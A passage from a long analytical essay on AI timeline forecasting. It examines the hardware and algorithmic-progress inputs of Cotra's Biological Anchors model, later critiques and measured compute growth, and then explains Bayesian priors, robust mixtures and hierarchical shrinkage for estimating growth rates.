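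At Cotra's rate, hardware takes eight years to improve by a factor of 9.4. This mistake moves the forecast dates by only about two and a half years, because spending is also growing and algorithms are also improving. But neither the standard error of a slope nor any adjustment to the slope would have accounted for it.

### Algorithmic progress

For algorithms, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Astral Codex Ten reprints the passage that explains how she used it. Hernandez and Brown trained six leading image classifiers, released between 2012 and 2019, until each matched the 2012 accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. A line through the six points shows the required computation halving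 about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.68× a year.

The same paper reported a similar pace in a much older field, mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers). On fixed hardware, the time commercial software took to solve a standard set of these problems halved every 13 months from 1996 to 2017.

The other source was Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra did not study it in detail, because it mostly predated deep learning and its results were hard to convert into amounts of computation saved. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who knew the work, thought it was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

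Cotra then slowed these rates because both sources dealt with narrow problems that had clear benchmarks, which large groups of researchers could optimise directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so any fall in the compute needed to train one would have to come indirectly, from methods developed for other purposes. Such a model might also depend on progress in several partly separate areas, such as vision, language and motor control, and the slowest could hold back the rest.

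The result was a different halving time for each anchor, together with a limit on the total gain.

| Anchor | Median requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Halving time (years) | Largest total gain | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 3.5 | 100× | 23 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 | 100× | 20 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 3 | 1,000× | 30 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 | 1,000× | 20 |
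| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2 | 10,000× | 27 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2 | 100,000× | 33 |

The horizon is roughly how much experience a model needs before its performance can be judged, from about a second of text to years of activity. Cotra gave the anchors that require less computation slower progress and lower limits, reasoning that if training a transformative model already takes little computation, there is less room to reduce it. Weighted by Cotra's probabilities for the anchors, the average halving time is about 2.4 years, which is equivalent to progress of 1.33× a year. This is close to the 30% a year that later comparisons attribute to the model.

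The report gives no formula for getting from Hernandez and Brown's halving time of 16 months to these figures, which are between 1.5 and 2.6 times as long. Hadshar, trying to reconstruct the adjustment, guessed a factor of 1.7. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust, and that some readers would think it more reasonable to adjust in the other direction.

Cotra also acknowledged that the inputs were weak in general. Of the model's four main components, Cotra had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Cotra called the hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and thought they were more likely than any other numbers in the report to be knowably mistaken, having neither read the chip industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. The hardware rate later held up well and the algorithmic rate did not, so the warnings didn't show where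 the largest error was.

Cotra's adjustment amounts to multiplying Hernandez and Brown's rate by about 0.5. Epoch AI made the same kind of adjustment more explicitly in its 2023 timeline model, multiplying its computer-vision trend by roughly 0.66. Epoch AI's factor has a distribution, so uncertainty about the adjustment carries through to the final dates. Cotra's model could not reflect this uncertainty because each halving time was a single number.

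### Single numbers and overconfidence

The main complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report* is that the training requirement had a very wide distribution but the growth rates were point estimates, so uncertainty about those rates did not affect the probabilities for each year. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), made the same objection and concluded that the model was overconfident. Hobbhahn wanted the hardware and algorithmic rates to have distributions that change over time.

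How much a single number hides depends on the horizon. If the logarithm of the requirement has a standard deviation of s_R, and the combined growth rate has one of σ, then the gap between required and available computation after τ years has a standard deviation of

√(s_R² + (σ·τ)²)

Suppose s_R is 5 OOM and σ is 0.1 OOM a year (both numbers are invented). After 30 years, uncertainty about growth widens the total spread from 5 to 5.8 OOM, or by about a sixth. A moderate spread in the growth rate adds little because the requirement is already so uncertain. If σ is 0.3 OOM a year instead, the total spread after 30 years is 10.3 OOM, and growth contributes more of it than the requirement does.

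A reader of the critique pointed out that adding this uncertainty raises the probability of both early and late dates. The critique concluded that the proper adjustments would push the forecast later, but only because it used a slower rate of hardware improvement.

Hobbhahn also put different numbers into the model. The table shows three versions next to Cotra's. The "independent impression" is Hobbhahn's personal view at the time, which includes considerations from outside the model.

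| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, independent impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic halving time (years) | 2 to 3.5 | 1.3 to 1.6 | 1 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.6 |
| Hardware doubling time (years) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 10th percentile | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 | 2028 |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 75th percentile | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |

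Several reasons supported the algorithmic change. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, seemed to be improving faster than vision models. Cotra's estimate also left out the compilers, programming libraries and other software that help developers get more out of their chips. And AI was starting to contribute to its own progress, for example by finding faster ways to multiply matrices.

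Hobbhahn also made other changes that bring the dates forward, so the 16-year difference between the two main medians does not measure the effect of faster algorithms alone. In the best guess, Hobbhahn cut the computation needed to run a transformative model by 1.5 OOM relative to Cotra's, and reduced the weight on the evolution anchor from 10% to 3% and on the genome anchor from 10% to 1%.

Hobbhahn's best guess for the algorithmic halving time, 1.3 to 1.6 years, is also close to Hernandez and Brown's original 16 months, so it mostly removed Cotra's adjustment. Even the aggressive version, at 1.7× to 2× a year, is well below later estimates of 3×.

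The slower hardware rate was Hobbhahn's only disagreement that pushed the dates later, and Hobbhahn withdrew it in December 2023. It had relied on performance with 32-bit numbers, while AI developers were using shorter formats and tensor cores. Hobbhahn now thought that hardware was improving faster than Moore's law when those were included. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* shows how much the number format can change the measured rate. For one earlier study, it lists 0.068 OOM a year for 32-bit arithmetic and 0.164 for a 16-bit format with fused operations, or doubling times of 4.4 and 1.8 years. By the time of the withdrawal, Hobbhahn's median had moved to 2030 or earlier.

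### Assumed and actual growth

John Crox's 2025 report card is the source for the gap between the 3.6× a year that the older models assumed and the actual 10.7×. It used Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 to assess a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, which extended Biological Anchors by letting AI speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the criticisms also apply to Cotra's model.

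Dividing out the algorithmic part leaves an assumed growth in physical compute of about 2.8× a year. Because the inputs multiply, taking logarithms separates each one's contribution to the miss.

| | Assumed yearly growth | Actual yearly growth | Gap (OOM a year) | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8× | 3.6× | 0.11 | 24% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× | 0.36 | 76% |
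| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× | 0.47 | 100% |

Astral Codex Ten considers the spending and hardware forecasts fairly accurate. Part of the remaining gap in physical compute comes from longer training runs, which neither older model included.

A single rate of 3.6× a year also leaves out a change in Cotra's assumptions. Spending had to double about every six months, or grow 4× a year, to reach a billion-dollar training run by 2025. With hardware at 1.32× and algorithms at 1.3×, that gives combined growth of about 7× a year. Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, with a cap later on, which lowers combined growth to about 2.4×. Cotra's near-term growth in physical compute, 5.3× a year, almost exactly matches the 5.2× implied by Epoch AI's current figures of 3.5× for spending and 1.49× for hardware. On this comparison, the entire shortfall up to 2025 comes from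 algorithms.

Slightly wider inputs would not have fixed this. Cotra's central estimate of algorithmic progress was 0.12 OOM a year, and a later estimate is 3× a year, or 0.48 OOM. That difference of 0.36 OOM a year adds up to 11 OOM over 30 years if nothing limits the gains. Even a range from a third of Cotra's rate to three times it would have reached only 2.3× a year, which is below the later estimate.

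Correcting the rate alone would not have been enough either, because the model also limits total gains. At 3× a year from 2020, algorithmic progress would reach the short-horizon anchor's 100-fold limit in just over four years, in 2024, and the medium-horizon anchor's 1,000-fold limit in a little over six, in 2026. With the faster rate and unchanged limits, Cotra's model would show rapid progress for a few years and then none.

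When Crox put the newer numbers into Davidson's model, its date for artificial general intelligence moved to about 2030. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a much lower estimate of the computation required, although Astral Codex Ten presents it all as the effect of correcting growth.

### How much of the error came from the adjustment

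Cotra's algorithmic input could have been too slow because the source data were slow or because Cotra slowed them further. Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted 1.68× a year separates the two:

log10(3.0/1.3) = log10(3.0/1.68) + log10(1.68/1.3)

0.363 = 0.252 + 0.111

By this calculation, the source data account for about 70% of the miss and the adjustment for about 30%. The adjustment's share is 23% for anchors with a two-year halving time and 36% for the human lifetime anchor, which has a halving time of 3.5 years.

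The split is different when measured in years. With Cotra's spending and hardware rates, effective compute closes a gap of six OOM after 2025 in 15.6 years if algorithms improve at 1.3× a year, 12.1 years at the unadjusted 1.68×, and 8.0 years at 3×. The adjustment therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 7.6 years of error, or nearly half. An extra 0.1 OOM a year saves more time when growth is slow.

The 30% also assumes that Cotra would have subtracted the same 0.11 OOM a year from any source's estimate. If the adjustment was proportional, the forecast rate would still have been too low with a better source. Cotra roughly halved Hernandez and Brown's rate, and halving a correct 3× a year on the log scale gives only 1.7×, so the adjustment would have caused about 65% of the miss. Cotra's reasons concerned the difference between narrow benchmarks and a transformative model, which would apply to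 any benchmark, so it is at least as natural to read the adjustment as proportional as to read it as fixed.

Astral Codex Ten explains the slow progress reported in the source by saying that measured progress varies by a factor of ten depending on how hard the task is. Matching AlexNet was easy by the end of the period, and researchers had already found most of the savings. Harder tasks at the frontier had more room for improvement. Cotra argued that a narrow benchmark should overstate progress because researchers can optimise for it directly. Astral Codex Ten's explanation implies the opposite, because researchers can also run out of improvements on a narrow task.

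Two readers of Cotra's 2022 update raised evidence that algorithmic progress might be faster than Cotra assumed. One pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also found faster halving times for some transformers and some systems trained by reinforcement learning, which were closer than image classifiers to the systems Cotra wanted to forecast. This reader still had some sympathy for Cotra's caution. The other had heard from Jaime Sevilla and others that newer data suggested a doubling every year, and asked whether Cotra still believed in 2.5 years. In the update, Cotra had described all the trend forecasts as simple extrapolations that had received little thought. Cotra proposed linking progress to investment in research, so that both hardware and algorithms would improve faster if AI became profitable, but did not revise the algorithmic rate.

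### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

All of these shares depend on the figure of 3× a year, which is an estimate. Hadshar cites Epoch AI's December 2022 estimate of a 0.75-year halving time, or 2.5× a year. In a review of its 2025 publications, Epoch AI wrote that models become three times cheaper to develop each year. *The Price of Progress* also gives about 3×, and METR assumes 5× in its 2026 timeline model.

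| Algorithmic gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Share of the miss due to the adjustment | Share due to the source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Sevilla's view, as relayed in 2022 | 60% | 40% |
| 2.5× | Epoch AI, 2022 | 39% | 61% |
| 3× | Epoch AI, 2025; *The Price of Progress* | 31% | 69% |
| 5× | METR's assumption, 2026 | 19% | 81% |

The table uses the fixed version of the adjustment. Every figure in it implies that the adjustment made the input worse, because they are all above 1.48× a year, the halfway point between the unadjusted rate of 1.68× and the adjusted rate of 1.3×. Cotra's caution would have helped only if progress had been slower than that, with a halving time longer than about 21 months. For a sceptic who thinks the true rate is around 1.5×, the unadjusted input is too high and the adjusted input too low by about the same amount.

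The two figures measure different things, though, so at most part of the difference between them is measurement error in the older one. Hernandez and Brown held the dataset and the target accuracy fixed, so their 1.68× includes only gains from better networks and training methods. Epoch AI's 3× also includes gains from better data. If a third of that 3×, on the log scale, came from data, then algorithms in the narrow sense improved by about 2.1× a year, and more than half of Cotra's error came from her adjustment. A timeline model still needs the full 3×, because training with less compute brings the forecast date forward whatever the cause.

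*The Price of Progress* measures a different quantity because it starts from benchmark prices. Those prices fall when better training methods let a smaller model do the same work, but also when improvements make models cheaper to run without saving anything in training. Its agreement with Epoch AI's figure is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two measurements of the same quantity. METR's 5× is only a guess and adds little evidence about past growth.

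Epoch AI has acknowledged problems with its estimate for language models too. The few data points come from different evaluations, and the method cannot separate better algorithms from better training data. Its 2025 review illustrates the 3× figure with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a strong model cheaply using three techniques: more compact attention (the mechanism that relates each word to earlier ones), an improved mixture of experts (a network that uses only some of its parts for each word), and training the model to predict several words at once. The example shows that large savings are possible, but several improvements arriving together in one model are weak evidence for a steady yearly rate.

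Some gains also depend on model size. The transformer beats older designs at the scale of today's largest models but does worse at small scale, so tests on small models understate how much it improved the largest ones. Other gains come from tuning that suits one family of models and doesn't carry over to the next, which would make the measured rate too high for a forecast.

For the near future, this disagreement matters less than it did for Cotra, because spending is growing quickly. At Epoch AI's current rates for spending and hardware, effective compute grows by six orders of magnitude in 5.9 years if algorithms improve 2× a year, and in 4.2 years if they improve 5×. If spending stops growing, the same increase takes 12.7 years at the 2× rate and 6.9 years at the 5× rate.

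## Bayesian priors on growth rates

Cotra chose by hand how far to move a fitted rate, but Bayes' rule can calculate this. The forecaster states a belief about the rate as an informative prior, which is a distribution held before using the data. How far the rate moves then depends on how precise the prior and the data are. In the running example, suppose the chip expert estimated 0.10 ± 0.03 OOM a year from knowledge of factories and chip designs, without having seen the price trend. If the estimate had drawn on that trend, the calculation would count the trend twice.

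### Combining the trend with the expert's belief

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density of each possible rate b by the likelihood of the data at that rate:

p(b | data) ∝ exp(−(b − b̂)²/2s²) × exp(−(b − μ₀)²/2σ₀²)

Here b̂ and s are the fitted rate and its standard error, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the sum of two quadratics in b is another quadratic. The result, called the posterior, is therefore normal too. Collecting the terms in b² and b gives its standard deviation σ₁ and mean μ₁:

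1/σ₁² = 1/s² + 1/σ₀²

μ₁ = (b̂/s² + μ₀/σ₀²) / (1/s² + 1/σ₀²)

The prior here is conjugate, meaning that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. The posterior's precision, the reciprocal of its variance, is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the estimate from the data. The posterior mean is the average of the prior mean and that estimate, weighted by their precisions.

The trend has a precision of 1/0.02² = 2,500 and the expert's estimate 1/0.03² = 1,111, so they get 69% and 31% of the weight. The posterior mean is 0.128 OOM a year, with a standard deviation of 0.017. At the mean rate, the price of computation halves every 2.36 years. Over ten years, the amount of computation a dollar buys grows 19-fold (95% range 8.9 to 40), compared with 25-fold using the trend alone and 10-fold using the expert's estimate alone.

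Because the weights depend on squared errors, an overconfident expert can substantially distort the posterior mean. If the same expert had given a margin of ±0.015, the expert's weight would be 64% and the posterior mean 0.114. The formula includes no check on whether the narrower margin is justified.

### Measuring a prior in years of data

A standard deviation of 0.03 is hard to judge by itself. It helps to ask how many years of data would pin down the rate equally well. In Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, a rate estimated from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, where K is the standard deviation of a single year's change. A prior is therefore worth

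m₀ = K²/σ₀²

years. If the trend's 0.02 comes from ten yearly changes, K is 0.063 OOM and the expert's belief is worth 4.4 years. The posterior mean is then the average of ten years at 0.14 and 4.4 years at 0.10.

Each new year's change moves the posterior mean by 1/(m₀ + m + 1) of the gap between that change and the previous mean. Even a year in which price-performance rose by 0.30 OOM would raise the estimate only from 0.128 to 0.139 OOM per year.

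The number of years of data that an expert's margin is equivalent to depends on how noisy prices are. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. In natural logarithms, the noise level K is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology improving by 0.14 OOM a year, K is 0.115 OOM. With that much noise, it would take 33 years of prices to reach a standard error of 0.02, and the expert's ±0.03 would be equivalent to 15 years of prices. An expert who can't explain what evidence they have that is equivalent to 15 years of data should probably give a wider margin.

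If fluctuations around the trend line are temporary, the standard error of a fitted slope shrinks faster as the record grows. If a ten-year record has a standard error of 0.02, a record with a standard error of 0.03 would then be 7.6 years long. The posterior is the same whether or not the fluctuations are temporary, because it uses only the two margins.

### Priors from other technologies

A forecaster without an expert can base a prior on how fast technologies usually improve. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Converted to OOM a year, their rates of improvement have a mean of 0.047 and a standard deviation of 0.067. A few very fast technologies, led by DNA sequencing at 0.36, raise the mean above the median of 0.03. The four electronic hardware technologies among the 53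 (transistors, memory chips, hard disks and laser diodes) have a mean of 0.205 and a standard deviation of 0.040.

The next table combines each of these priors with the trend of 0.14 ± 0.02.

| Source of the prior | Prior (OOM a year) | Posterior (OOM a year) | Halving time | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip expert | 0.100 ± 0.030 | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 2.36 years | 19× |
| 53 improving technologies | 0.047 ± 0.067 | 0.132 ± 0.019 | 2.27 years | 21× |
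| Four hardware technologies | 0.205 ± 0.040 | 0.153 ± 0.018 | 1.97 years | 34× |

The broad class lowers the rate a little, and the narrow hardware class raises it by more, so choosing the reference class is another judgment, like choosing the window. The hardware class looks more relevant, but it has only four members, and their records come largely from the decades before chip progress slowed in the mid-2000s. The broad class has a selection problem because it leaves out technologies that failed to improve, such as nuclear power, which became more expensive.

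Christopher Magee and colleagues assembled another possible reference class, which *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) describes as 28 technological domains measured by 71 performance metrics. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports that these domains improve by 3.1% to 65% a year, or 0.013 to 0.22 OOM. That range includes the trend of 0.14 but is too wide to move the estimate much. Later work in the same line is more useful because it predicts a domain's rate from its patents. A prior made this way wouldn't use the domain's own price history, so it would be closer to independent of the trend.

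A hierarchical model estimates the class and its members together. It assumes that each technology's true rate comes from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and shrinks each fitted rate toward the group mean:

shrunken rate = (1 − B)·b̂ + B·μ, where B = s²/(s² + τ²)

This is the precision-weighted average again, with the group as the prior. A simple estimate of τ² is the variance of the fitted rates minus their average squared standard error, because part of the spread between technologies is estimation error. For the four hardware technologies, that error makes up about half of the variance, and subtracting it lowers τ from 0.040 to 0.027. The laser diode has only 13 years of prices, so its rate moves 64% of the way to the group mean, from 0.156 to 0.187. The transistor has 38 years, and its rate moves only 28% of the way, from 0.217 to 0.214. The corrected τ raises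 the chip trend's posterior from 0.153 to 0.163.

Plugging in a single estimate of τ is called empirical Bayes. With four technologies, τ is very uncertain. A fully Bayesian model would give τ its own prior, called a hyperprior.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, applied the same idea to forecast errors. They collected costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, over 10 to 39 years, and tested six proposed laws of progress by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, did best, and a steady exponential trend did almost as well. Their error model treated each technology as a draw from an ensemble, so it needed three parameters rather than 124 to describe the differences between technologies. Those differences were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws, so the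 technology being forecast matters more than the choice of curve.

Neither study shrinks growth rates. Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panels uses solar's own rate and takes from the other technologies only the correlation between successive price changes. Some shrinkage might help, since in their tests progress at horizons beyond about 11 years tended to be slightly slower than the trends predicted, although few series were long enough to test this.

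Wright's law adds little independent evidence. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a 2017 follow-up, compared the two methods and found that their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. A forecaster who used one as a prior for the other would therefore get a margin of error that was far too narrow.

### Asking an expert for a prior

Few experts can state a standard deviation directly. In structured elicitation, an interviewer instead asks for percentiles in familiar units, before showing the expert any data, and fits a distribution to the answers. The chip expert might expect a dollar to buy 10 times as much computation in ten years, with a 10% chance of less than 4.1 times and a 10% chance of more than 24 times. Taking base-10 logarithms and dividing by ten gives rates of 0.100, 0.061 and 0.138 orders of magnitude per year. In a normal distribution,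 the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is 0.03.

The main danger is that the percentiles experts give are too close together. Farmer and Lafond compared their solar forecast with two elicitation studies. In one, the individual experts' distributions looked narrow compared with Farmer and Lafond's, though the experts were forecasting the cost of electricity, not of panels. In the other, the experts' probabilities of very cheap panels by 2030 were comparable to Farmer and Lafond's.

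Language models can also supply priors, with the same problem. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) collected priors from three models for a comparison of two radiotherapy treatments for brain cancer. The informative prior for the hazard ratio, a measure of relative risk, had a median of 1.54 from ChatGPT, 1.10 from Gemini and 1.07 from Grok. Grok's prior was also about ten times as precise as ChatGPT's. The study reached the same conclusion with all three, and nearly the same estimates with a prior that contained almost no information, so the patient data must have outweighed the priors. The choice of prior would matter more in a forecast based on a short series of chip prices.

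### When the prior and the data conflict

In the normal-normal formula, the posterior standard deviation depends on the two margins but not on how far apart the estimates are. Suppose the trend had been 0.25 ± 0.02 and the expert still believed 0.10 ± 0.03. The gap is 4.2 times the combined standard deviation. If both margins were right, a gap this large would occur about once in 30,000 cases. The formula still gives 0.204 ± 0.017, as narrow as before. Its 95% range, from 0.171 to 0.236, excludes both the expert's estimate and the trend's.

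Something has gone wrong in such a case, and usually it is one of the margins. The forecaster can allow for this in advance with a prior that has heavier tails than a normal distribution. One option is a Student t distribution, which gives large surprises much more probability. Another comes from clinical trials that borrow patients from earlier studies. Schmidli and colleagues proposed in 2014 to average the informative prior with a vague one, in a method that *Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* describes. For a growth rate, this robust mixture prior is

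p(b) = (1 − w)·N(b; μ₀, σ₀²) + w·N(b; μᵥ, σᵥ²)

where N is a normal density, the second component is the vague one, and w is the probability that the informative belief doesn't apply. The data update each component separately. They also update w, according to how well each component predicted the observed trend:

w′ = w·mᵥ / (w·mᵥ + (1 − w)·mᵢ)

Here mᵢ and mᵥ are the densities of the fitted rate under the informative and vague components, each with variance σ² + s².

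Suppose the prior gives a weight of w = 0.1 to a vague component of 0.10 ± 0.15 and the remaining 0.9 to the expert's belief. A trend of 0.25 has more than 800 times the density under the vague component that it has under the expert's belief. The vague component's updated weight, w′, is therefore 99%, and the posterior is close to the trend.

| Prior | Posterior if the trend is 0.14 ± 0.02 | Posterior if the trend is 0.25 ± 0.02 |
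|---|---|---|
| Normal, 0.10 ± 0.03 | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 0.204 ± 0.017 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom, centre 0.10, scale 0.03 | 0.129 ± 0.018 | 0.240 ± 0.021 |
| 90% normal, 10% vague | 0.128 ± 0.017 | 0.247 ± 0.020 |

With mild disagreement, the robust priors change almost nothing. In the strong case, the mixture raises the ten-year gain from about 110× to 295×.

Someone still has to choose w. *Multivariate Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing for Repeated Measures Data* notes that w is in principle a belief, but that trial designers often set it to limit false positives. *Incorporating individual historical controls and aggregate treatment effect estimates* cites work on how hard the choice is, since it depends on the investigators' confidence in the old data. In the example, the starting value of w hardly matters when the conflict is extreme, since even 1% rises to 89%. It matters most when the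 conflict is moderate. With a trend of 0.19, the posterior mean is 0.163 if w starts at 1% and 0.184 if it starts at 50%.

The vague component can also be too vague. If its standard deviation were 15 instead of 0.15, it would put most of its probability on absurd rates and very little near 0.25. Its final weight would then be 60% instead of 99%.

Combining a heavy-tailed prior with a normal likelihood assumes that the expert is wrong whenever the prior and the data conflict sharply, so the posterior follows the data. With a normal prior and a Student t likelihood for the trend, the same numbers give 0.129 ± 0.034, and the posterior stays close to the expert's estimate. That would be the better answer if the trend of 0.25 had come from a one-time switch in number format. So before making the prior robust, the forecaster has to judge whether the expert's belief or the fitted trend is more likely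 to be badly off.

### Simulating the futures a prior implies

A prior on a rate can look reasonable and still imply ridiculous futures. Before any data come in, forecasters can check for this by drawing rates from the prior, projecting each one forward, and seeing whether the results are believable. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) describes the same procedure for forecasts made after fitting, drawing the model's parameters from the posterior, then next year's shocks, then the number of failed hard drives.

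The expert's prior of 0.10 ± 0.03 gives plausible results, with the price of computation halving every 1.9 to 7.3 years in 95% of draws. The vague prior of 0.10 ± 0.15 gives implausible results when used alone. In a quarter of draws, a dollar buys less computation over time, and in one draw in 40 it buys more than 75 million times as much after twenty years. With a 10% weight in a mixture, the vague prior still produces a few of these futures in a simulation until data rule them out.

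Supposedly neutral priors can fail because a uniform prior on halving times is not uniform on rates. Suppose one forecaster considers every halving time from one to five years equally likely, which gives a median of three years, or 0.10 OOM a year. A second forecaster considers every rate in the same range, from 0.06 to 0.30 OOM a year, equally likely, which gives a median of 0.18, or a halving time of 1.7 years. Over ten years, the first median implies a tenfold gain and the second a 64-fold gain, though both forecasters meant to express ignorance.

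The average of the simulated gains can mislead too. If the growth rate has a Student t prior, the expected gain is infinite, so the simulated average does not converge as the number of draws increases. Medians and percentiles avoid this problem. Farmer and Lafond forecast median costs for a similar reason.

### Epoch AI's Bayesian index

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI switched its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, to a Bayesian model. The index relies on a method from educational testing called item response theory. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

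1 / (1 + exp(−α_b·(C_m − D_b)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, and α the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. According to Epoch AI's published methodology, the priors are as follows.

| Quantity | Prior |
|---|---|
| Capability and difficulty | Uniform from −50 to 50 |
| Slope of each benchmark | Lognormal with median 1 and a shared log-scale spread |
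| Noise of each benchmark | Lognormal with a shared median and log-scale spread, cut off at 0.5 |
| Shared spreads of slope and noise | Lognormal, median 0.5, log-scale standard deviation 0.5 |
| Shared median of the noise | Lognormal, median 0.1, log-scale standard deviation 0.5 |

The slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, so the estimates for a benchmark with few results also draw on results from the others. At the median spread of 0.5, the middle 95% of slopes cover a sevenfold range. Capability and difficulty are not pooled this way. After fitting, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, which leaves no uncertainty in those two scores.

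The flat priors have a strange implication: on a benchmark with a slope of 1, roughly nine in ten scores would be close to zero or perfect. The expected score is between 1% and 99% only if capability and difficulty are within 4.6 units of each other, and two random draws from −50 to 50 are that close about 9% of the time. This does little harm where a model has plenty of informative scores, and Epoch AI only includes models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%. For scores near 100%, other choices matter more. Epoch AI changes a perfect score to 99.9% before fitting because the statistical model can't handle exactly 100%, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the index depends on this choice.

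Models need stronger priors when data are sparser. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four skills and adds groups of human test-takers. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the model does not converge on a single solution without priors that impose an order, including a fixed ranking of the human groups.

Epoch AI's model contains no prior on the pace of progress. Neither it nor the earlier version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses release dates or training compute. The growth rate is estimated afterwards by plotting capability against time. Fitting an ordinary least-squares line to those points amounts to using a flat prior on the slope, so a forecaster can add an informative prior at that stage without first removing another one.

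### Priors in recent AI forecasts

Explicit priors on growth rates remain rare in AI forecasting. Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors are the best-known explicit priors in the field, but they concern the yearly chance that artificial general intelligence arrives. Sarma and colleagues explain that Davidson extended Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. In its simplest form, if the chance in the first year was p₁ and n years have passed without success, the chance in the next year is

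1 / (1/p₁ + n)

With p₁ at 1 in 300 and 70 years of failure (both chosen for illustration), the annual chance is now 1 in 370. The prior acts like 300 years of data, so seven decades of evidence lower the chance by only a fifth. Sarma and colleagues report central estimates from the middle of the century to the 2030s, depending largely on whether a "trial" is a year of research or a given increase in computation.

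*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a Bayesian model to METR's time-horizon data, up to GPT-5.2, with priors placed directly on how ability grows over time. A straight line, two accelerating curves and one that levels off all fit about equally well, but their forecasts diverge widely. The prior on the curve's shape therefore matters more here than any prior on its current slope. The author let AI coding tools choose the priors and judged the results "reasonable enough", which is a casual way to choose inputs that drive the forecast. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) cite disagreement over whether growth in time horizons will accelerate as one reason for looking beyond that trend.

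Other forecasts contain an unstated prior. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Treated as one year of growth from the five-hour record, this forecast is a prior of about 2.3 ± 0.8 doublings a year. METR then estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after its predecessor, implying a pace of 6.1 doublings a year. But that estimate has a standard deviation of almost one doubling, which over so short a gap makes the pace uncertain by about 4.5 doublings a year. Precision weighting therefore gives the new measurement only 3% of the weight and raises the year-end forecast from 24 to 26 hours. Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours, while METR reported 27 hours in November. The match with METR's figure is partly luck, because the calculation assumes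 steady growth and ignores the possibility that Opus 4.6 was a lasting jump. A forecaster with other evidence, such as experience of using the model, could justify a larger change.

The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is also, in effect, a Bayesian update. The input distributions of the AI Futures Model are the prior, and keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI gives a sample from the posterior. The 1.7 comes from a much less exact estimate by METR, which put Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate, said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Applying that share on a logarithmic scale turns 2 into 1.7 and the range into 1.2 to 2.4. The low end is no higher than the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues used for May, which would mean no acceleration in six months. Weighting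 each run by how well it fits the whole range, instead of keeping only those near 1.7, would carry this uncertainty into the forecast dates.

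## Widening intervals that are too narrow

Bayes' rule takes the margins of error as given. If the fitted trend's standard error of 0.02 OOM a year is too small, the trend gets too much weight and the posterior comes out too narrow. A forecaster who suspects this can multiply the standard error s by a widening factor k, a number above 1, and draw the rate from

N(b̂, (k·s)²)

where b̂ is the fitted rate. The centre doesn't move. With k = 2, the running example's 0.14 ± 0.02 becomes 0.14 ± 0.04, and its 90% range grows from 0.107–0.173 to 0.074–0.206 OOM a year. At the slow end of the new range the price of computation halves every 4.1 years, and at the fast end every 1.5 years.

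### Setting the factor from past coverage

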